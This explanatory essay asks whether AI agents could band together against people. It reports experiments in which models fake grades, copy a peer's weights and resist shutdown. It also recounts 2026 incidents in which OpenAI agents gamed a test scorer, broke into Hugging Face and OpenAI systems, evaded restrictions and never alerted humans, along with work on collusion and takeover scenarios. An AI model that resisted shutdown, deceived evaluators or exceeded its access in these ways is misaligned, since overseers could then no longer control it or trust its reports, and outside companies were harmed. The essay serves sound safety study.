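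A generous grade might just be a mistake, so the researchers counted only the difference between the grades and a baseline. To measure feigned compliance, they compared runs in which the model thought people were monitoring it with runs in which it thought they weren't.

Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is inconvenient, but the user can give the job to another model, whereas a user who receives a false grade may never find out.

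Most models also resisted their own shutdown more when they knew that a peer existed. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same effect in a separate experiment with four models:

| Experiment | Model | Resisted own shutdown, no peer | Resisted own shutdown, peer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 31% |
| Yang | GPT-4o | 1% | 43% |
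| Yang | Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 83% |

Yang also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Some of the models overrode the shutdown, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied fully.

Independent researchers later repeated the main peer-preservation tests on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of peer. In most tasks, models again gave more protection to peers with better records. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had altered the model. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any single figure, including the 99.7%.

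### Solidarity or something else

The researchers did not know why the models did this. They suggested a general reluctance to harm other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They also considered role-playing and imitation of patterns in the training data. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai favoured the imitation explanation, since models learn from human writing and humans tend to protect each other.

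Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, doubted that models feel solidarity. He thought it more likely that they "are just doing weird things" that people should try to understand better. Yujin Potter responded to such criticism by saying that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and that the researchers never claimed to have found a motive.

If models were loyal to AIs as such, they should protect an AI more than a human in similar trouble. The researchers who repeated the tests checked this with four models by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job over a bad grade. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. A general reluctance to harm others would produce this result, and so would imitation of people who don't want to get a colleague fired.

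The comparison is imperfect because losing a job and being deleted are different harms. If a model considered dismissal much worse than deletion but protected the human and the AI equally, it would be favouring the AI. Equal protection also doesn't show which one a model would save if it could save only one. Another useful test would be to threaten an ordinary program, such as an old payroll system, with deletion. If models tried to rescue that too, they might simply be reluctant to delete things.

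Another explanation is the wording of the scenarios. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research, published in March 2026, on earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid shutdown. The scheming almost disappeared when the prompts did not stress the importance of achieving the user's goal. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that models stopped resisting shutdown once their instructions clearly prioritised it, even if they would be wiped and replaced.

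Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts had not stressed the importance of the task. That deals with Google DeepMind's concern, but some models might still have inferred that the user had overlooked the shutdown and would not want it. This is more plausible for a request to clear disk space than for a grading task with clear rules. Confusion also seems an unlikely explanation for Kimi K2.5's behaviour, because in 99% of the runs in which it misbehaved, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement that it was going against its instructions and a justification for doing so.

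Models may also have recognised that they were in a test, as some critics told Axios. The scenarios were about a fictional company called OpenBrain, which shares its name with the leading AI company in Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario. A model that had learned about AI 2027 in training might have taken the name as a cue to act like the AIs in that story. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's weights even when the researchers ran it in software that companies use for real agents, but the scenario was still invented.

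Some training documents may unintentionally encourage peer-preservation. Kahn points out that Anthropic says in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, that it will try to preserve the weights of retired models. Claude might infer from this that deleting a model is serious, even if it has no loyalty to that model.

It is hard to predict whether more capable models will protect their peers more often. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, peer-preservation mostly declined with size. Larger models may have learned more from safety training or may be better at spotting tests. More reasoning before acting made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less often.

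Further training may change the form of the behaviour without reducing it. Across three training stages of a small model, OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of misconduct stayed between 15% and 18%, but the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% while the rate of feigned compliance rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who looked only for copied weights would have thought training was solving the problem.

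These experiments test for a disposition to protect others, but a coalition needs much more than that. The peer didn't ask for help or promise anything in return, and the model that helped it acted alone during one short task. Members of a coalition would have to expect something from each other and keep to a plan over many tasks, even when they would gain by abandoning it. Kokotajlo's scenario also requires AIs to have lasting aims of their own, and a model can rescue a peer without having any.

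Reluctance to harm a peer could still help a plot by making informers rarer. If it cut the chance of informing from 5% to 1% for each of twenty independent plotters, the probability that none of them informs would rise from 36% to 82%. But a plot against people would harm people, so models that are as reluctant to harm humans as to harm other AIs would have a reason to expose it. The models' protectiveness also grew with good past cooperation, so AIs that worked closely with people might become more protective of them.

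### Preferring text that models wrote

AIs could also favour each other without intending to. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would choose. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Human judges chose between the same kinds of pairs without knowing which text the model had written.

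| Item | Author of the machine text | Models choosing the machine text | People choosing the machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people matters because the machine text might simply have been better. For products, people preferred the human text while models strongly preferred the machine text, so the two groups were using different standards. But there were only 13 human judges, all research assistants, and the models are now several generations old. Some models also tended to choose whichever text came first, as Llama 3.1 did in 73% of its choices between a human and a GPT-4 product description. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which stops this tendency from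 favouring human or machine text but can hide part of a real preference.

The models did not noticeably prefer their own writing to that of other models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the same experiments. For products, models chose the machine-written text 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves and 77.5% when another model had. Across all three kinds of item, the preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). An experiment of this size would have had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point preference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, showed no sign of favouring each other's text either.

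Żatuchin contrasts this with an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Models relied on their own passages about 15 percentage points more than on those by other models. But they also favoured passages by models from the same family. A model's own passage is likely to match the answer it would give without any passage, which may be why it relies on that passage more.

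Familiar style may explain much of the models' shared preference for AI-written text. Żatuchin cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If so, a person who asks a chatbot to rewrite an advertisement gets the same advantage as an AI seller. People who write their own advertisements would be at a disadvantage, and Laurito and colleagues worry that AI agents could gradually push them out of markets. This could happen without a coalition among the models, since each could be searching for the best product for its user.

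A preference for machine prose might help AIs recognise each other as AIs, but it would do little to help copies of one model find each other. Two other studies that Żatuchin cites found no consistent ability among ten models to recognise their own output.

### Choosing the same answer without talking

Kokotajlo thought that AIs might settle on "all the AIs against the humans" as a focal point without discussing it. In simpler situations, models are fairly good at finding focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, players picked an answer, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to pick the same answer as a partner.

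The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers score about 1. Suppose ten players have four options. If seven choose the first option and the other three players each choose a different one of the remaining options, two random players match with probability (7 × 6)/(10 × 9), or 47%. Multiplying by four gives a score of about 1.9.

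In the main comparison, seven models matched each other more often than people did when told just to pick an answer. When they had to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often used cultural knowledge, while models relied on cues such as which option was in the middle. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists.

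Models from the same family coordinated substantially better because their answers varied less. This supports Kokotajlo's suggestion that copies of a model, or closely related models, would act together more easily. But models could also find human focal points. When Aharon and colleagues asked them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or beat the human scores on both sets of questions.

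Aharon and colleagues also matched GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of students in a bargaining game. Both players had to say who should get each of several disks on a board, and both were penalized if they disagreed. The model played much like a strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player, and both sides scored well. It coordinated with humans even though each side had an incentive to claim more of the disks.

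Matching answers to a quiz is also much easier than joining a revolt, because nobody loses anything by choosing the popular answer. A stag hunt is a closer comparison, since a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) included a version in which a player who cooperates gets 4 if the other does too and nothing otherwise. A player who plays safe gets 3 if the other cooperates and 2 if not, so cooperating is better only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. How the models cooperated depended on their provider and generation, so a mixed group of AIs might find it harder to trust one another than copies of one model would.

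### Collusion, exploitation and whistleblowing

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied coordination at others' expense, whereas nobody in the quiz stood to lose if the players coordinated. Teams of agents had to schedule meetings, divide up software work or transfer hospital patients, and every agent was supposed to do what was best for the whole team. The researchers gave two agents on some teams a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one.

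For each agent, the researchers calculated how much better it could have done by acting differently while the others' actions stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if this shortfall was smaller for its members than for the rest of the team. The researchers also had another model rate the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

Without any instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence of collusion, because if the private channel made no difference, chance alone would produce 11 or more rises about a third of the time. The rating of the messages rose by at least one point in only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, and more models than before showed a clear rise in the rating. Chance alone would produce 15 or more rises in advantage only about 1% of the time.

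In one private conversation without that instruction, an agent claimed a task and suggested that its partner take a different one so they wouldn't duplicate work, which most people would call good teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to communicate.

The victims of the collusion were also AIs, and in most teams all the agents ran the same model, so two copies often gained at the expense of other copies. In some tests, the researchers told colluders to influence the rest of the team with misleading advice or false claims to authority, and this often worked. In others, agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague, and more of the team believed it when more agents repeated it. So copies of a model do not automatically side with every other copy, and a short instruction can set them against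 each other. This is closer to what Hanson expects, because the agents' alliances depended on the roles that people had given them.

Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". These agents may have lacked the skill to follow through, in which case more capable models might carry out such plans. Pairs did better when one member controlled the hospital's shared resources. Monitoring the private messages and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

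*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, October 2026) reported that some AI agents can recognise willing partners in public discussion, although only one of the three models tested did so without guidance.

Agents also sometimes oppose each other's misconduct. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which many agents worked on mathematics and could exchange public posts, private messages and successful solutions. One agent found a way to cheat the system that checked their work. The trick spread through the shared solutions and later through messages, and some initially reluctant agents adopted it under competitive pressure. Other agents then challenged the cheating without prompting from the researchers.

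The agents that cheated did not need to be loyal to each other, since copying the trick helped each of them compete. The agents that objected were the kind of informer that Davidson thought could expose a plot. All the agents could report problems through a private channel, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

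## AI agents that organised without permission in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked another company. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Unlike the models in the peer-preservation experiments, these agents organised themselves over several days and broke into real systems, so the incident is much closer to what Kokotajlo and Hanson were arguing about.

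*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### A test that many agents could not pass

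OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and a particular flaw in it, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't lead to the flag.

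The hardest tasks seem to have driven the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one the models had solved before.

Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags by cheating. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags, but they spent days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging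 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

### How the cooperation grew

The organising began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a short message, visible to other agents, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents had started another message board about five hours earlier, but it was much less active. The busier board became a focal point, and newcomers could see at once where the others were.

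By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, about 37,000 shared information or ideas and 19,000 asked for something. Fewer than 4,000 were mainly about coordination.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board. It had a much larger budget, so it could do more work before its run ended. The first agent sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent then assigned jobs to hundreds of agents, many of which passed parts of their jobs on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. It never had full control. It sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were directing the attack on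 Hugging Face.

Agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They used "hold" to tell others to wait and "veto" to block a plan, and they called the agent in charge of a job its "owner". In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked at what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and put the copy in place when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

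On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature showed that a message came from the same agent as earlier messages with that signature, but not that the agent was trustworthy. At least 19 agents signed a total of 429 messages.

Most surprisingly, agents took risks for the group. Some experiments could ruin an agent's chance of passing, or end its run, while producing information that only the others could use. The main coordinator told some agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones that were nearly out of budget. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, then apparently went ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise. Another still had a very large budget but concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it thought it was probably disqualified already.

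These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, because an agent that expects to fail loses little by failing sooner. An agent with better prospects was more careful. It had proposed one of these experiments and prepared to run it, but cancelled after estimating that the experiment might have a 20% chance of spoiling its own result. Even so, many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of the free riding that holds back human revolts.

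### Where the coordination failed

Agents often ignored the rules. One noted that many others were violating a hold, but decided to keep to it. Another found that somebody it had told to wait had changed its work anyway. In a message that OpenAI published, an agent complained that a group was blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. One agent announced a fairly risky plan and gave others about 40 seconds to veto it. None did, so it went ahead.

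Any agent could post under any name, and the signatures only partly solved this. In at least one case, an agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The group also held false beliefs. When the agents' machines restarted in waves, some agents announced a pattern from very little data, and one told a team to prepare for a restart but gave the wrong time.

The attack also relied on a few coordinators. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the group shut them down. The eleven most important coordinators were all gone by early that day, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

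Stopping agents was easier than keeping them from organising again. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, apparently without realising how important it was, and agents had a new one two days later. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running a different unreleased model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. They didn't have to know or trust the earlier agents to use their work. In a later account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in the November 2026 newsletter *AI #195*, OpenAI said that five agents had built on others' work that day to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

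### Why agents joined, and which refused

At first, about 20% of the agents on the board took part in the attack on Hugging Face. After one agent showed that the attack could work, the share rose to over 90%. The investigators had AI analysts read the records of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour on 11 July and list the reasons each agent gave. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
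|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Almost all of them expected to find something that could help with their own test. Concern for other agents was a reason for about a fifth of them, though Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

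Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company. It resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. It was right to seek permission, but the agent that posted the message had no authority to give it.

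Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. OpenAI says that some agents withdrew, and quotes reasoning from two. Others objected to particular tactics. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset through a system the group had broken into, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

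None of these objections reached a human. AI analysts searched the records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none tried. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

The agents' silence weakens Tom Davidson's hope that an informer would expose a plot. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of informing, at least one would very probably have done so. But nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, so their choices may not have been independent. Nobody had offered them a reward for informing or given them an obvious way to do it, either. Developers could run a similar test with a clearly marked reporting channel and count how many agents use it.

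### Whether this was a coalition against humans

The agents colluded, since they worked together against the rules of the test and the company running it. They also combined their abilities to attack Hugging Face and shared what they took. But their aim was to pass a test. They attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold useful information, and they would have had the same reason to attack it if AIs had owned it. They put great effort into deceiving the automated scorer, but investigators found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people.

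People had also created the agents' common interest by giving thousands of them the same kind of test at the same time, scored so that one agent's success did not lower another's score. If OpenAI had ranked the agents against each other and passed only the top tenth, sharing a useful discovery would have helped an agent's rivals. The agents might then have shared far less, but the incident provides no evidence either way.

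About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The research model therefore cooperated with a different model, but both came from OpenAI, and there were too few GPT-5.6 Sol agents to show how a more evenly mixed group would behave.

Training probably explains some of the teamwork. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, normally through an official tool for dividing up work. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found their own ways to communicate, and training then reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, became much more frequent.

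The agents may therefore have organised because people had built them for teamwork, rather than because they calculated that an alliance of AIs would serve them. Developers can change how they build agents. OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But companies want agents that work well together, so they will probably keep training for the skill that made this incident possible.

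The agents sided with each other when they had no human allies to choose instead. No human took part in their conversations, and nobody offered them anything to leave the group. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if people were competing for their help.

Still, these agents started out working for people, as Hanson expected, each on a task from OpenAI. Within days, hundreds of them were working together on a project that OpenAI did not want. They had no grievance against people and no plan for the world. A large group of AIs may therefore be able to do serious harm without being a coalition in Kokotajlo's sense.

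### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour during training in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

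The investigators received the records of about 1,300 agent runs, many of them millions of words long. This was too much for any team to read in six days, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The Sol agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. This may have made those agents look better intentioned, more impressive or better coordinated than they were. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

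GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. The agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the records, apparently to test their methods. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the figures on motives and dissent, which depend on how AI analysts interpreted the agents' reasoning.

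Some critics doubted that the investigation was independent. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, as saying that groups such as METR need to stay on good terms with OpenAI to keep their access. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about the report, but they stand by its conclusions.

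### Halfway to a takeover, a tribe or a story

Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, felt that the incident was more than 50% of the way from the cheating by AI models that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks the next step would be for agents to keep a group of copies running secretly inside an AI company. These copies could weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work. In August 2026 she thought that agents would probably be capable of keeping such a group running secretly within six months.

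Cotra's 50% is her impression of how far things have moved, not a probability, and the second half may be harder. The July agents were trying to pass a test and had no obvious reason to keep going afterwards. A secret group that recruited its successors would need aims that lasted beyond any one run. However, the first coordinator's handover and the events of 19 July show that a project can continue after the agents that began it are gone. Cotra also notes that these agents made little effort to hide from people, so a group that did try could be much harder to find.

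In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, psychologist Michael Morris (2026) argues that the agents acted as a tribe, and that people were wrong to call them a swarm, in which each member just reacts to its neighbours, as ants and birds do. The agents developed shared norms, then made sacrifices for the group, and finally created institutions that let it continue as members came and went. Morris believes that these steps emerged spontaneously among the agents, and that human culture evolved through the same steps over a vastly longer time.

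"Spontaneously" is too strong a word, because OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate. These models also learned from human writing, which contains many examples of committees, vetoes and appeals to keep a promise, so they did not have to invent them. Morris says swarms are vulnerable because a few compromised members can lead all the others astray. One of the July agents obeyed the "GO" message, which shows that they had this weakness too.

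The computer scientist Cal Newport is sceptical of the more dramatic accounts. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, he at first explained the swarm as a way for one program to split a long job into smaller ones. He corrected this on 1 September, after readers pointed out that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of separate agents. His other objections, which don't depend on that mistake, are that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions, and that models trained on many stories about rebellious AI may write in that style when a prompt mentions that they are AIs.

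This is a good reason to be cautious about the table of motives and the agents' talk of sacrifice. It matters less for the agents' actions, because they passed on files, carried out assignments and ran experiments that ended their own runs, whether or not their written reasoning reflected why they did so.

In a part of his newsletter that he writes with AI assistance, Venkatesh Rao argues that a real resemblance can tempt people to embellish a story with details that the evidence doesn't support. An agent that spends its remaining budget on an experiment for others does something that resembles sacrifice, but this doesn't show that it felt loyalty. Rao thinks the agents made a similar mistake when they built an elaborate theory of the scorer on a few lines in a paper. He also criticises people who dismiss the incident as an ordinary security failure. In his view, the agents clearly made their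 own plans and to some extent created their own organisation, but nobody has shown that they invented their own ultimate goal.

That distinction is useful because a coalition against humans would need all three. Rao also proposes that researchers fix the security mistakes, give many agents a safe place to leave messages, set them difficult separate tasks and see whether they organise again. If they did, bad security would explain how the original agents got out but not why they worked together. Researchers could also vary whether agents believed the others were copies of themselves, which would test Kokotajlo's suggestion that copies are especially likely to combine.

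### The agents on a German wiki

A separate case that came to light in September 2026 is a rough version of part of Rao's test. Von Arx and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki about programming. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were probably not the group that attacked Hugging Face.

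These agents had the harmless job of looking up facts on the web to answer a series of questions, usually five, with as little as about a minute for some of the later ones. OpenAI apparently meant them to read the internet but not write to it. In late May they began posting links useful for their tasks. In mid-June their activity jumped, and they started messaging each other directly, pooling answers and sharing ways round their restrictions. When one noticed that the site's administrator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup with a name that would come last. Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the site on 21 June, and the agents' activity stopped abruptly the next day.

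Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that agents can start to organise even when their task is harmless, as the wiki agents did. A hacking test with reduced safeguards is therefore not necessary for this to happen. But the wiki agents also came from OpenAI and may have had similar training, so their behaviour could reflect that training rather than a more general tendency among AI agents. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards, which suggests that OpenAI's training is not the whole explanation.

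People soon found more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes over 100 messages in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa, and about 30 edits to a high-school chemistry wiki. A group of volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the wiki report and the AI 2027 scenario, told Axios he had not expected such clearly misaligned behaviour so soon.

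Outsiders can see what the agents posted on the wiki but not the reasoning behind it. The posts show agents helping each other to cheat and trying to keep their pages from being lost. It is unclear from the posts what the agents would have done if helping others had left them worse off.

### Hostile talk on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had attracted attention months earlier. It opened in January 2026 and let people connect their own agents and watch them post and reply to one another. Unlike the OpenAI agents, which did a great deal together but said little about humanity, some Moltbook accounts called for the end of human rule, though they took no action towards it. Screenshots of agents founding a religion or proposing a secret language spread widely, and some people took them as signs of an AI society turning against its makers.

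People were behind much of this. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how often people had intervened. Agents left to themselves checked the site at regular intervals, and human prompting disrupted this pattern. By that measure, about 15% of active accounts were running on their own and about 55% showed signs of human influence. The timing was inconclusive for the rest. Li also traced six of the most famous episodes, including the hostile manifestos, and found that none had clearly begun with an agent acting on its own.

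Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human influence, and an agent that posts on its own may still be following a personality its owner wrote. An owner who tells an agent to play a rebel will get rebellious posts, whatever the model would otherwise have written. Hostile, friendly and businesslike posts on Moltbook are therefore equally poor evidence of whether AIs want to unite against people.
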